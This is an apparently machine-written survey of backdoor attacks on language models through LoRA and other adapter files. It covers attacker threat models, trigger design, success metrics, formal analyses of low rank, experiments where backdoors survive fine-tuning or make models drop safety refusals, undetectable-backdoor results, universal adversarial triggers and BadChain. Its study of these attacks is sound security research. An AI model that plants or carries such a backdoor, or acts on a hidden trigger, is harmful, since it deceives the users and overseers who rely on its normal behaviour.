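# Backdoor Attacks Through Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning: What the Attacker Must Know, Control and Want

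## Backdoors, adapters and the parts of a threat model

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour that somebody implants so that it appears when a chosen trigger is present in the input and stays hidden otherwise. A model with a backdoor might answer thousands of customer questions correctly, then recommend a fraudulent website when one particular phrase comes up. Backdoors are older than today's language models. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a 2017 attack in which Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and gave those pictures a false label. The trained classifier assigned the false label to other pictures with the patch.

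An attacker no longer has to train or distribute a whole language model to plant a backdoor in one. Many people customise a large model by loading a small add-on file, often made by a stranger and shared on a public hub, and that file can contain the backdoor.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Most of a language model's computation is multiplication by large matrices of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples for a narrower job, such as summarising conversations or sorting messages. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each job produces another complete copy of the model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of one copy of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as 350 gigabytes, so copies for a hundred jobs would take up 35 terabytes.

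Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids the copies by training a small set of parameters while the rest stay frozen. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the PEFT method that Hu and colleagues proposed. It leaves a weight matrix W of the base model alone and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and it is much smaller than d or k. B starts out filled with zeros, so before training BA is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes A and B and never W. (In practice a constant also scales BA.)

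A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers and A has another 65,536. Together they have 131,072 trainable numbers, about 0.8 percent of the number in the original matrix.

BA is a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and every entry in it can differ from zero, so the 0.8 percent figure does not measure the size of the change to the model. The rank limits the complexity of that change. A reduces the 4,096 numbers arriving at the matrix to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096, so everything the adapter contributes at that point has to pass through 16 channels. A backdoor is essentially one conditional rule, and 16 channels per matrix, across many matrices, may be enough to hold it. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, suspects that researchers have neglected adapters because they assumed their small size was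 a safeguard.

Whoever deploys the model can add BA to W once and store the result, which does not slow the model, or keep the two separate and swap corrections for different tasks. With rank 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the correction file for GPT-3 was about 35 megabytes. When the two are separate, a user can check the base model against its published hash, a short digital fingerprint, and the check will pass because nobody has altered that file. But the model runs with the weights W', which the hash of W does not cover.

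LoRA is one of several PEFT methods. Bottleneck adapters add small trainable layers inside the model's blocks. Prefix tuning trains vectors that precede the user's text, which leaves less room for input. Soft prompts replace the words of a written prompt with trainable vectors. "Adapter" originally meant only the bottleneck layers, but it now usually means the file of trained PEFT parameters, which people share separately from the base model and load on top of it.

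### What counts as a backdoor

The trigger is the word, phrase, topic or pattern that activates the backdoor. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, list altered characters, single words, whole sentences, grammatical constructions and literary styles as triggers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, add themes and cues that work across languages, and prefer to think of a trigger as a class of conditional patterns. A defender who searches only for suspicious strings would miss many of these triggers.

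*Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions that an attacker who tampers with an existing adapter aims to meet. M denotes the clean adapter and M' the altered one.

- On ordinary inputs for the adapter's task, M'(x) ≈ M(x).
- For some input x with the trigger, M'(x) is one of the outputs the attacker wants.
- On every input without the trigger, M'(x) differs from M(x) by less than a small amount ε.

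A single success is enough to satisfy the middle condition as written, but Chen and colleagues explain that they want reliable activation. Any practical attacker would want the same, which is why experiments report a success rate. The last condition is stricter than the first because it also covers inputs outside the adapter's task, which a tester might try.

Some other attacks resemble backdoors from the outside. An adversarial input, which NIST calls an adversarial example, is one that an attacker modifies so that a finished model gets it wrong. The attacker exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates one. A rough test is to try the same input on a comparable model with clean training. A backdoor trigger should have no effect on that model, but an adversarial input often works on other models too.

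Prompt injection exploits the way applications mix trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. The attacker writes text that overrides the developer's instructions, sometimes placing it in a web page or document that the model will process later. This attack also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but a backdoor trigger can be delivered through the same web page.

Untargeted data poisoning and backdoor attacks can both start with bad examples in the training set. An untargeted attacker wants the model to perform worse overall, whereas a backdoor attacker needs accuracy and similar measures to look normal. NIST classes untargeted poisoning as an attack on availability and notes that ordinary monitoring of those measures usually exposes it.

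Malicious code in a model file is a different problem from a backdoor in the weights. The code runs on the computer that loads the file, regardless of what anyone types into the model, and scanning files for vulnerabilities is a natural defence. An adapter that contains only weights can pass such a scan and still have a backdoor in them. NIST says that new methods are needed to detect that kind of tampering.

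The boundary between backdoors and what Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift is less clear. Further fine-tuning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, or too many harmless ones, without a trigger. One attack can cause both this drift and a backdoor.

### Goals, knowledge and access

A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and limits. Without one, a success rate of 95 percent is hard to interpret, because the attacker might have controlled every step of training or only slipped a few examples into a public dataset.

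Backdoor attacks vary in their goals. Lelle gives the attacker three: the adapter should match a benign one on standard task measures, the trigger should work with high probability, and the number of poisoned examples should be small. The last matters less to an attacker who owns the whole training set than to one hiding examples in someone else's. Li and colleagues add persistence, meaning that the backdoor survives later fine-tuning or merging with other adapters, and transfer to other languages, tasks or model families. They observe that no single study pursues all of these goals. Two attacks with the same success rate may therefore have met different goals.

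The usual labels for an attacker's knowledge are white-box (the attacker knows everything about the system), black-box (next to nothing) and gray-box (anything between). These labels are hard to apply here because someone who trains an adapter has white-box knowledge of that adapter but may know nothing about the prompts its users will write, the further fine-tuning they will do or the scans they will run. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by asking separately what the attacker knows about the downstream task and its data, the victim's fine-tuning configuration, and the defences.

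Attackers differ most in their access, and four positions cover most cases. The input-only attacker can change what the model reads but not its training data or weights. The data-only attacker can place examples in somebody else's fine-tuning data but does not run the training. The adapter publisher trains an adapter and releases it for others to load. The adapter repackager alters an adapter that somebody else made and releases it again.

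| Attacker | Prompts and other input | Training examples | Training procedure | Adapter weights | Base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-only attacker | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Data-only attacker | Only by a separate route | Some | No | Only through the examples | No |
| Adapter publisher | Only by a separate route | All | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adapter repackager | Only by a separate route | Own substitutes, not the originals | Own further training, not the original run | Yes, in the altered copy | No |

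The last column is "No" in every row because none of the four attackers can change the copy of the base model that other people download. An attacker who could publish a poisoned base model would be in a stronger position than any of them.

Real cases don't always fit into one row. A customer of a commercial fine-tuning service uploads all the training examples and can query the finished model, but has no direct access to its weights. Li and colleagues treat this as a separate type of access. They also put everyone who distributes a poisoned adapter into one category, which hides a difference between the publisher and the repackager. The repackager in Chen and colleagues has the adapter's weights, its configuration file and any documentation for the task, but not the training data. To keep the adapter working normally, the repackager must first reconstruct what normal inputs look like, whereas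 the publisher already has them.

An attack may also use less than its threat model permits. In Lelle, the publisher can rewrite the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and choose when to stop training, but the attack only adds mislabelled examples to an otherwise standard training run. The result is therefore also relevant to an attacker who controls only the training data, although that attacker usually gets one attempt, while a publisher can test an adapter and try again before releasing it.

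### How the trigger reaches the model

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input. For predictive models such as classifiers, NIST says backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the test data, which includes the inputs a deployed model receives. Three of the four attackers in the table don't control those inputs by position alone, so each needs some other way for the trigger to reach the model.

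The attacker may be able to reach the input later, sometimes easily. The adapter in Lelle screens text for prompt injection on behalf of another application. The threat model rules out inserting content into a consumer's prompts, but a screening tool exists to process text from strangers, so the attacker can still send in a message containing the trigger. Content-moderation models and assistants that summarise incoming email are open in the same way. A tool is much harder to reach if only a company's own staff can query it and it works only on files they wrote.

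The alternative is a trigger that ordinary users type of their own accord. Chen and colleagues use both designs. For a safety classifier and for an adapter that masks personal data, the trigger is a fixed sentence that nobody is likely to enter by accident. For a chatbot and a medical question-answering adapter, it is a topic that people ask about. Users then activate the backdoor themselves, so the attacker does not need to control test data or do anything else after releasing the adapter.

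In exchange for this convenience, the attacker gives up control over who sees the behaviour and when. NIST says in its glossary that the trigger must be rare in normal operation, so that the system stays effective and users do not become suspicious. A topic trigger makes this condition harder to meet, because the topic must be common enough to come up in use but rare enough that routine testing misses it.

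Li and colleagues describe a stranger case in which the user activates the behaviour by quantizing the model (storing its weights at lower precision to save memory) or by ordinary fine-tuning. These attacks are borderline cases of backdoors because the input doesn't need to contain a particular phrase or topic. The examples in the survey tamper with a released model's own weights, not with an adapter.

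An attacker who plans to deliver the trigger personally already has the access of an input-only attacker. Changing the weights is therefore worthwhile only if the backdoor achieves something that input alone could not, or achieves it more reliably or with a less conspicuous input. This trade-off between changing inputs and changing models can be stated formally.

### Measuring an attack

Three measures recur in the experiments. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the output the attacker wants. Clean utility is performance on inputs without the trigger, usually measured as accuracy on the adapter's stated task. False trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the backdoor behaviour appears.

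Suppose an adapter labels messages as harmful or safe, and the attacker wants harmful messages that contain the trigger to pass as safe. A tester has 100 harmful messages and 100 safe ones. Without the trigger the adapter gets 190 of the 200 right. It wrongly labels 6 safe messages as harmful and 4 harmful messages as safe. Clean utility is 95 percent. The tester then adds the trigger to the 100 harmful messages, and 90 of them come out as safe, an attack success rate of 90 percent. The false trigger rate is 4 percent, from the 4 harmful messages that passed as safe with no trigger present. (The safe messages don't enter into it, because "safe" is the right answer for them.)

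The backdoor may not have caused those 4 errors, since a clean classifier makes mistakes too. Chen and colleagues measured a false trigger rate of 4.7 percent on a safety classifier before they tampered with it, and zero on three other clean adapters, which were for a chatbot, medical questions and masking personal data. The rise above the clean adapter's rate is therefore more informative than the rate itself. Even a small rise can matter to an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because at 10,000 requests a day, one extra percentage point means 100 more odd responses that users could notice.

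Clean utility was also measured in different ways. The measure was classification accuracy for the safety classifier, a score for the quality of generated text for the chatbot, and a rating by another language model for the medical answers. A two-point drop on one measure is therefore not comparable to a two-point drop on another, even if both appear in a single column of percentages.

A pair of training runs by Lelle shows how little clean utility can reveal. One adapter had no poisoned examples and the other had a working backdoor. Both scored 0.957 on clean accuracy, and both caught 91.7 percent of the malicious prompts when the trigger was absent. With the trigger present, 1.7 percent of malicious prompts got past the first adapter and 100 percent got past the second. The comparison uses one run of each, on a test set of 116 prompts, 60 of them malicious, so the exact match in clean scores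 is partly luck. A set that small can also miss rare events. An adapter that showed no false triggers in 60 attempts could still have a true rate of nearly 5 percent.

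## Formal analysis of input attacks, weight attacks and low rank

An attacker who wants a wrong answer from a model can change the input, the weights, or both. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (Pang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) formulates all three attacks as one optimisation problem. The paper studies image classifiers and does not consider LoRA, but its formula applies to any model and allows a direct comparison between an attacker who changes only the input and one who tampers with weights.

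### Efficacy, fidelity and specificity

Pang and colleagues judge an attack by three criteria. Efficacy is whether the model gives the output the attacker wants. Fidelity is how little the attacker changes the input. Specificity is how little the attack affects the model's behaviour on other inputs.

Write θ for the model's weights and ℓ(x, t; θ) for a loss that is small when the model gives output t on input x. An input-only attacker leaves the weights at their original values θ₀ and looks for an x, close to some ordinary input x₀, that makes the loss small. An attacker who can only tamper with weights leaves x₀ alone and looks for a new θ. The joint problem combines the two searches:

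min over θ in Θ(δ) of the average over x₀ in T of [ min over x in X(ε, x₀) of ℓ(x, t; θ) ]

T is the set of inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and t is the output the attacker wants for each. X(ε, x₀) contains every input within distance ε of x₀, so ε is the input budget. Θ(δ) contains every set of weights whose predictions differ from the original model's by at most δ on average over a reference set of other inputs. The model budget δ limits changes in behaviour, so an attacker may alter every weight as long as the predictions on the reference set stay nearly the same.

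If δ = 0 and there is a single target, the model is fixed and the attacker searches only over x, which produces an adversarial input. If ε = 0, the input is fixed and the attacker has to poison the model. A backdoor uses both budgets, but the attacker must make the same change, called the trigger, to every input in T and wants the same output each time.

An attack with a topic trigger is a backdoor attack by the usual definition, but this scheme classifies it as poisoning with a large T. Users set off the chatbot's backdoor by asking about a certain subject, and nobody alters their questions, so ε is zero.

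The specificity constraint is nearly the same as clean utility. In their experiments, Pang and colleagues count the reference inputs on which the poisoned model and the original disagree, so a changed answer counts against the attacker even if it corrects a mistake. The constraint is also an average. If δ allows 1 percent of predictions to change, an attacker could concentrate all the changes on one rare kind of input and get all of those wrong. The third condition in Chen and colleagues prevents this by limiting the change on every input without the trigger.

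An attack cannot succeed with both budgets at zero, so every successful attack loses some fidelity or specificity. Pang and colleagues measured the trade-off between these losses on four image tasks. In one task, a network sorted pictures of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, with 88 percent accuracy before any attack. They drew 1,000 test pictures at random, gave each a random target diagnosis, and recorded the probability the model assigned to that target. They divided the fidelity loss by the amount an attack needs when it changes only the input, and the specificity loss by the amount an attack needs when it changes only the weights, so a loss of 0.2 means a fifth of that amount.

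At a fidelity loss of 0.2, changing the picture alone raised the model's confidence in the wrong diagnosis to about 0.25. At a specificity loss of 0.2, changing the model alone raised it to about 0.4. Making both changes together raised it above 0.8. The model change had little effect on accuracy. Reaching 0.9 confidence through the model alone lowered the lesion classifier's accuracy by 1.62 percentage points, and a specificity loss of 0.2 corresponds to a fifth of that, or about a third of a point.

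Pang and colleagues explain this geometrically. The target input lies some distance from the boundary between two classes, on the correct side. An attacker who can change only the model has to push the boundary out past that input, which creates a bulge, and every other input inside the bulge also changes class. If the attacker first moves the input part of the way towards the boundary, a shallower bulge is enough. In a space with many dimensions, a bulge's volume shrinks much faster than its height, so fewer other inputs change class. On traffic signs, using 5 percent of the full input change reduced errors on other inputs by more than 48 percent.

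These figures are dated and come from image classifiers. A text attacker can't make such gradual changes to the input, because a word can't change by a twentieth of its range as a pixel can. The main algorithm also tunes the model to one target image at a time, so it doesn't produce the reusable trigger that the word "backdoor" suggests. Pang and colleagues later built a version with a shared trigger, tuning the trigger and the model together. On traffic signs, its attack success rate was 39 percentage points higher than that of an earlier method that tuned them separately, with triggers of the same size and transparency.

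### Goals without access

Pang and colleagues state that their formula assumes nothing about the attacker's capabilities or resources. It describes what an attacker wants. The four attackers in the previous section could all have the same goal, with the same ε and δ, but differ greatly in their ability to achieve it.

The input-only attacker can carry out only the inner search, over x. The data-only attacker can only influence the outer search, through a few training examples. The adapter publisher chooses θ, but only from the weights reachable by adding an adapter to the base model. The adapter repackager has the same freedom but must first build a reference set, because δ is undefined without one. The inner search also assumes that the attacker can submit x to the model.

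With LoRA, the publisher's outer search is limited to weights of the form W + BA, where BA has low rank. If this set contained no backdoored models, low rank would itself be a defence.

### Whether a small correction has room for a backdoor

A model can match the original on every reference input, making δ zero, and still behave differently on inputs unlike any in the reference set. Manoj and Blum (2021) quantified this gap in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* and proved that it determines whether a backdoor is possible.

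The analysis covers classifiers with two labels. The learner picks a rule with the fewest training errors from a fixed family. The attacker takes inputs with one label, applies a patch that does not change their correct label, gives them the other label and adds them to the training set.

As a toy example of the mechanism, suppose each input is a pair of numbers (a, b), where a lies between −1 and 1 and the correct label is the sign of a. In ordinary data b is always 0, so the rules "sign of a" and "sign of a + 3b" are both correct. When the attacker sets b to 1, the second rule always outputs "positive", since a + 3 is at least 2. Training on poisoned examples with b = 1 and a positive label pushes the model from the first rule to the second, and no test on ordinary data can distinguish the two rules.

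Manoj and Blum define memorization capacity as the number of separate sets of inputs, all absent from ordinary data, that the family of rules can label in any way while remaining correct on ordinary data. In the toy case it is at least one, because replacing 3 with −3 turns every patched input negative. If the learner can use only *a*, the capacity is zero. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the theorems that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity is nonzero for the inputs that valid patches can produce, and that no attack exists if the capacity is zero.

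Manoj and Blum show that when a linear classifier has far more dimensions than the data occupies, a random direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker does not even need to know which inputs are possible. The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the complexity of the family of rules and the success rate the attacker wants, and it does not grow with the clean dataset. The poisoned share of the training data can therefore shrink toward zero as the clean dataset grows, which helps an attacker who controls only data.

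If the patch is smaller than the margin between the two classes, a learner that requires a wide margin can detect heavy contamination, because it cannot perfectly fit a training set that is sufficiently contaminated. Restricting a learner can therefore work in principle, and the question is whether low rank restricts it in the right way.

A short calculation extends Manoj and Blum's idea to LoRA, which they do not analyse. At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row. When a vector of activations h (the numbers passing between layers) reaches the matrix, the adapter adds B multiplied by the number A·h. If A is at right angles to every h that ordinary inputs produce, A·h is zero and the adapter adds nothing until the trigger shifts h along A. Rank 1 is therefore enough for a conditional rule, provided that ordinary inputs leave some direction of the activations unused and the trigger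 can shift h in that direction.

The calculation rules out the simplest form of the defence, that a low-rank matrix cannot hold a backdoor, even though real activations leave few directions entirely unused and a real adapter must also learn its stated task. Low rank might still make a backdoor harder to learn during training.

### The kernel argument about LoRA

*Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same poisoned data. It argues that LoRA is more robust to backdoor attacks but less robust to untargeted poisoning.

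Their argument starts from gradients. The gradient of a model's output on one example lists how sensitive that output is to each trainable number. Multiplying the gradients for two examples entry by entry, and adding up the results, gives

K(x, x') = ∇F(x) · ∇F(x')

where F is the model's output. This is the neural tangent kernel. A large value means that a training step on one example also moves the output on the other, and a value near zero means that the two hardly interfere. Liang and colleagues take the kernel between a clean example and its poisoned version as a measure of robustness, with larger values meaning that poisoning disturbs training more.

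LoRA changes the kernel in a simple way. Because B starts at zero, changing A has no effect on the output at first, so only B has a gradient, and B receives the activations after A has compressed them. Where full fine-tuning has the product of h and h', LoRA has the product of Ah and Ah'. If only one layer differs between the two methods, the difference at that layer is

K(LoRA) − K(full) = hᵀ(AᵀA − I)h'

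where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvalue measures how far a matrix stretches vectors along a particular direction. AᵀA has at most r nonzero eigenvalues, and with the standard random starting values each is about 1/3. Subtracting I leaves r eigenvalues near −2/3 and sets all the others to −1. A matrix with no positive eigenvalues is negative semi-definite, which here means that no example can have a larger kernel with itself under LoRA than under full fine-tuning. For a layer 1,024 numbers wide at rank 8, 1,016 directions drop out of this term altogether.

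Liang and colleagues conclude that LoRA leaves training fewer directions to move in, and they connect this to what a backdoor requires. The model has to keep learning that a review is negative while learning that the same review with the trigger is positive. If the gradients for the clean and triggered versions lie along the same line, learning one interferes with learning the other. The attacker therefore wants the two gradients to have an inner product close to zero. An untargeted poisoner wants the reverse, since a few bad examples do the most damage when their gradients line up with those of the clean data.

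Decoupling appears to be harder in a small space, where random directions overlap more. Two random directions in 1,024 dimensions have a typical cosine magnitude of about 0.03, so they are almost at right angles. In 8 dimensions, the typical magnitude is about 0.35.

But the theorem does not establish this step, because it shows that gradients get smaller under LoRA, while decoupling depends on the angle between them. Smaller gradients alone would bring the product closer to zero, which is what the backdoor attacker wants. Liang and colleagues support the step with an intuition about angles, and the random-direction figures make that intuition plausible for a trigger chosen blindly. The figures are much weaker evidence about an attacker who controls training and can let A adjust to the trigger.

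The kernel also stays constant during training only if the network is infinitely wide. In practice, training changes both A and B. Liang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fine-tuning with prompts stays close to the constant-kernel case, but one of their own results doesn't fit it. In theory, the spread of A's initial values should have affected untargeted poisoning, but it had little effect in the experiments. They attribute this to the limits of the kernel approximation.

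The proof also treats the nonzero eigenvalues of AᵀA as if they all equalled their average. This is reasonable at rank 8, but at full rank A is a large square random matrix, and the eigenvalues of AᵀA spread widely around their average. The claim that full-rank LoRA with suitable starting values matches full fine-tuning exactly is therefore doubtful.

### The tests on BERT-large

Liang and colleagues tested their predictions on BERT-large, a language model much smaller than those behind current chatbots. They used six tasks with two possible labels, including judging the sentiment of film reviews, spotting duplicate questions and deciding whether a sentence is grammatical. They added a trigger to a random share of the training examples and set their labels to 1. To test the model, they put the trigger into test examples and measured how often it still answered correctly, repeating each run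 five times.

LoRA at rank 8 did up to 30 percent better than full fine-tuning on these triggered tests. It did substantially better on film reviews and duplicate questions, but about the same on grammaticality. As the rank rose from 4 to 512, LoRA became less resistant to the backdoor, while its accuracy after clean training stayed steady. With randomly flipped labels instead of a trigger, LoRA lost more accuracy than full fine-tuning, as the theory predicted.

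The agreement between theory and experiment is encouraging, but the experiments leave room for other explanations. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was ten times higher for low-rank LoRA than for high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning. Liang and colleagues tuned these rates so that each method performed well on its task. That is sensible for a practical comparison, but it means the learning rate changed along with the rank. It is unclear how this biased the results, because larger steps could help a model pick up the trigger, but LoRA also needs them just to learn at a similar speed.

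The main tests also used one fixed poisoning method. An appendix adds four more, and LoRA was more accurate than full fine-tuning on triggered inputs under all four, though the margin varied widely. It was about 10 percentage points for a trigger based on writing style, 6 points for a trigger made of several parts, and less than 1 point for an attack that kept the training labels correct. With a trigger in the instruction, full fine-tuning scored 51 percent and LoRA 53 percent, and both correctly labeled every positive example. Such low accuracy despite no errors on positive examples means that both models labeled nearly everything positive, so the backdoor succeeded against both.

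The advantage was also modest on a generative model. Liang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3.2-3B, which has about 3 billion weights, to drop its safety refusals when a trigger appeared. They tested three attacks, with 2 percent of the training data poisoned. The attacks succeeded 87 to 93 percent of the time with full fine-tuning and 85 to 89 percent of the time with LoRA. Each rate matches a whole number of prompts out of 99, so the test probably had 99 prompts, and the differences between full fine-tuning and LoRA would be 6, 4 and 2 prompts.

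In all these tests, the attacker can only poison the data and must accept whatever the training run produces. An adapter publisher who finds that the backdoor does not work can add more poisoned examples, train for longer or raise the rank. Experiments are needed to show whether rank still matters to such an attacker. Liang and colleagues advise using the lowest rank that the task allows. This makes sense for someone who trains an adapter on data they do not fully trust, but it offers little protection to someone who downloads a stranger's adapter.

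### Backdoors that are already in the base model

A user may also train a clean adapter on a base model that already has a backdoor. None of the four attackers can arrange this, and a published hash does not protect the user if the base model's publisher is the attacker.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, used data from a related task to plant backdoors in three base models, then fine-tuned the models on clean data. The trigger was either a rare word or an ordinary sentence. Before the clean fine-tuning, all the models had attack success rates above 95 percent. The table gives the percentages afterward, with full fine-tuning first and LoRA second.

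| Base model and trigger | Film reviews | Product reviews | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6 / 99.7 | 43.2 / 92.6 | 99.6 / 100 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 / 100 | 27.7 / 84.2 | 100 / 100 |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8 / 99.7 | 46.1 / 99.9 | 99.9 / 100 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 / 87.1 | 20.3 / 98.8 | 98.3 / 99.8 |
| LLaMA, word | 33.7 / 100 | 99.6 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 / 100 | 90.2 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

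LoRA left the backdoor working at least 84 percent of the time in all eighteen cases. Full fine-tuning did much better against the backdoor on film reviews but poorly on grammaticality, so it isn't a reliable defense either. Ordinary tests would have given a user little warning, because LoRA's clean accuracy on film reviews was between 92 and 96 percent.

The obvious explanation is that a low-rank correction is too simple to erase a backdoor. Luong and Chen disagree, and blame the correction's weakness and its direction. They analyse a linear classifier with weights W + sΔW, where ΔW is the LoRA correction and s is the constant that scales it. The classifier forgets the backdoor once s exceeds

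s* = [ρ(bd) / (ρ(cl) − ρ(tr))] × [σ(W) / σ(ΔW)]

Here σ is a matrix's largest singular value, the most that it can stretch any input. The three ρ terms are fractions. ρ(bd) is how strongly the base weights pull a triggered input towards the attacker's label, ρ(cl) is how strongly the correction favours the right label on a clean input, and ρ(tr) is how much the trigger can disturb that correction. The result holds only if ρ(cl) is larger than ρ(tr). (Luong and Chen define ρ(bd) as a lower bound on the pull, but the guarantee needs the actual value, or the maximum of 1 to be safe.)

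Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ(bd) is 0.5, the gap between the other two fractions is 0.25, and the base weights are 20 times stronger than the correction. Then s* is (0.5 / 0.25) × 20 = 40. The formula does not include rank.

Measurements on real adapters fit this account fairly well. In every layer that Luong and Chen compared, the largest singular values of the LoRA corrections were far below those of the base weights. The corrections also partly overlapped with the base model's main directions, which may include the ones that respond to the trigger. When Luong and Chen scaled up a finished correction on LLaMA, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, as expected if there is a threshold. At very large scales, clean accuracy also fell.

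They also suggest that the corrections were weak because the base models could already do the tasks, which left LoRA little to learn. This fits BERT, which started at 86 percent on product reviews. But it is less convincing overall, because LLaMA started at 51 percent on film reviews, close to guessing, and the backdoor still survived LoRA completely.

The best evidence against blaming low rank is RoRA, a modified method from Luong and Chen. Its correction is still low-rank, but it relies less on the base weights, is steered away from their main directions and is scaled up after training. On film reviews, the success rate of the word trigger fell from 99.7 to 7.5 percent with BERT and from 100 to 2.3 percent with LLaMA. Results were weaker on grammaticality, where the sentence trigger still worked 60 percent of the time on BERT and 75 percent on RoBERTa. Luong and Chen tested moderate-sized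 models and standard attacks, and their theory is largely linear, so their results show that a low-rank correction can suffice, but not that RoRA is a general remedy.

If ordinary LoRA training tends to preserve what the base model already does, the findings of Luong and Chen are compatible with those of Liang and colleagues, even though LoRA is safer in one study and more dangerous in the other. A clean base would resist some poisoning in the fine-tuning data, and a poisoned base would keep its backdoor. If Luong and Chen are right about the cause, the strength of the updates may also contribute to the rank effect on BERT-large, but the different learning rates make it hard to separate from rank.

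### What a defender could find in principle

Low rank may not keep backdoors out, and inspecting the finished model may not reveal them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test based on querying it will detect the change. For certain learning algorithms that use random features, the backdoor is undetectable even to someone with the architecture, weights and training data. In this second case, the attacker can follow the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers used in training.

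An adapter publisher has all of that access and more. But the stronger result covers particular algorithms, and Goldwasser and colleagues do not name LoRA training of a language model among them. The theorem also concerns purpose-built backdoors, so it does not imply that ordinary poisoned adapters will escape practical detectors.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, identifies a large class of attacks that lose part of this protection because the trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on m labelled examples is enough to install the rule, a defender who has m such examples can run the same training procedure and obtain a model that recognises triggers about as well as the attacker's does. The attacker therefore cannot install, through poisoned labels alone, a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

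Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when the key was designed to be hard to learn.

The argument covers a data-only attacker who mislabels examples, and a publisher like the one in Lelle, who runs the training but plants the backdoor only through labels. It does not cover an attacker who edits weights directly, tampers with the randomness of training or optimises the poisoned inputs against a secret. It concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko expects these to come from red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) or from analysis after an incident,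 so a user who has just downloaded an unfamiliar adapter will usually have none.

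## Experiments with attackers limited to prompts or to training examples

In the formal trade-off between changing inputs and changing models, an input-only attacker changes only the input, so the attack lasts only as long as the attacker's text stays there. A single word can be enough, though finding the right one may require more knowledge than the label "input-only" suggests.

### Universal adversarial triggers

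An attacker usually builds an adversarial input for one particular example. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for strings that would work in front of any input. Write τ for the string and τx for the input x with the string in front. In the notation of the previous section, they solved

min over τ of the average over x of ℓ(τx, t; θ₀)

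The attack leaves the weights at θ₀. The attacker starts with a neutral string and repeatedly replaces its words with others that make the output t more likely across a batch of inputs. Choosing the replacements requires gradients, so the attacker needs full access to some model during the search. Using the finished string only requires submitting text. Wallace and colleagues call these strings triggers, although they don't activate a backdoor.

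Adding one word to the front of positive film reviews cut a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 46 percent. Three words cut it to 29.1 percent, and ten words to 13 percent. The effect was stronger on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. When the correct answer was entailment, one added word cut the accuracy of three models from about 90 percent to 1.5 percent or less. Wallace and colleagues had not used one of those models in the search for words to add, and it did as badly as the others.

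This suggests that an attacker can prepare the string on a similar model without access to the target's internals. But the three models had all learned from the same dataset, and the best trigger words strongly predicted a particular label in it. When the right answer was contradiction, the added words lowered the models' accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Transfer was also inconsistent in reading comprehension, where the attacker wanted one fixed false answer to every question of a given type. The triggers produced that answer between 4 and 50 percent of the time on models not used in the search.

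The same method worked on text generation. A short string made the smallest public version of GPT-2 produce explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and the same string did so in 58 percent of samples from a version three times as large.

These attacks affect only inputs that contain the attacker's string. The model and its clean utility stay the same, so other users are affected only if the string reaches their inputs too, for example through a web page. Anyone who learns the string can reuse it. The strings are also conspicuous. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes earlier ones as ungrammatical and easy to catch with simple heuristics, and tries to find natural-sounding replacements for sentiment analysis.

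### Rules planted in the prompt

People often put a few solved examples before their question, and the model imitates them without any training, which is called in-context learning. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples also spell out the reasoning that leads to each answer. *BadChain* (Xiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tampers with some of those examples. Each altered example has a trigger in the question, an extra reasoning step, and the wrong answer that follows from that step. In arithmetic, for instance, the step multiplies the result by a constant. If the user's own question contains the trigger, the model tends to take the same step.

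Averaged over six reasoning tasks, the attack success rate was 97.0 percent on GPT-4, 87.1 on PaLM 2, 85.1 on GPT-3.5 and 76.6 on Llama 2. When the altered examples had a trigger and a wrong answer but not the extra reasoning step, the attack success rate never exceeded 18.3 percent.

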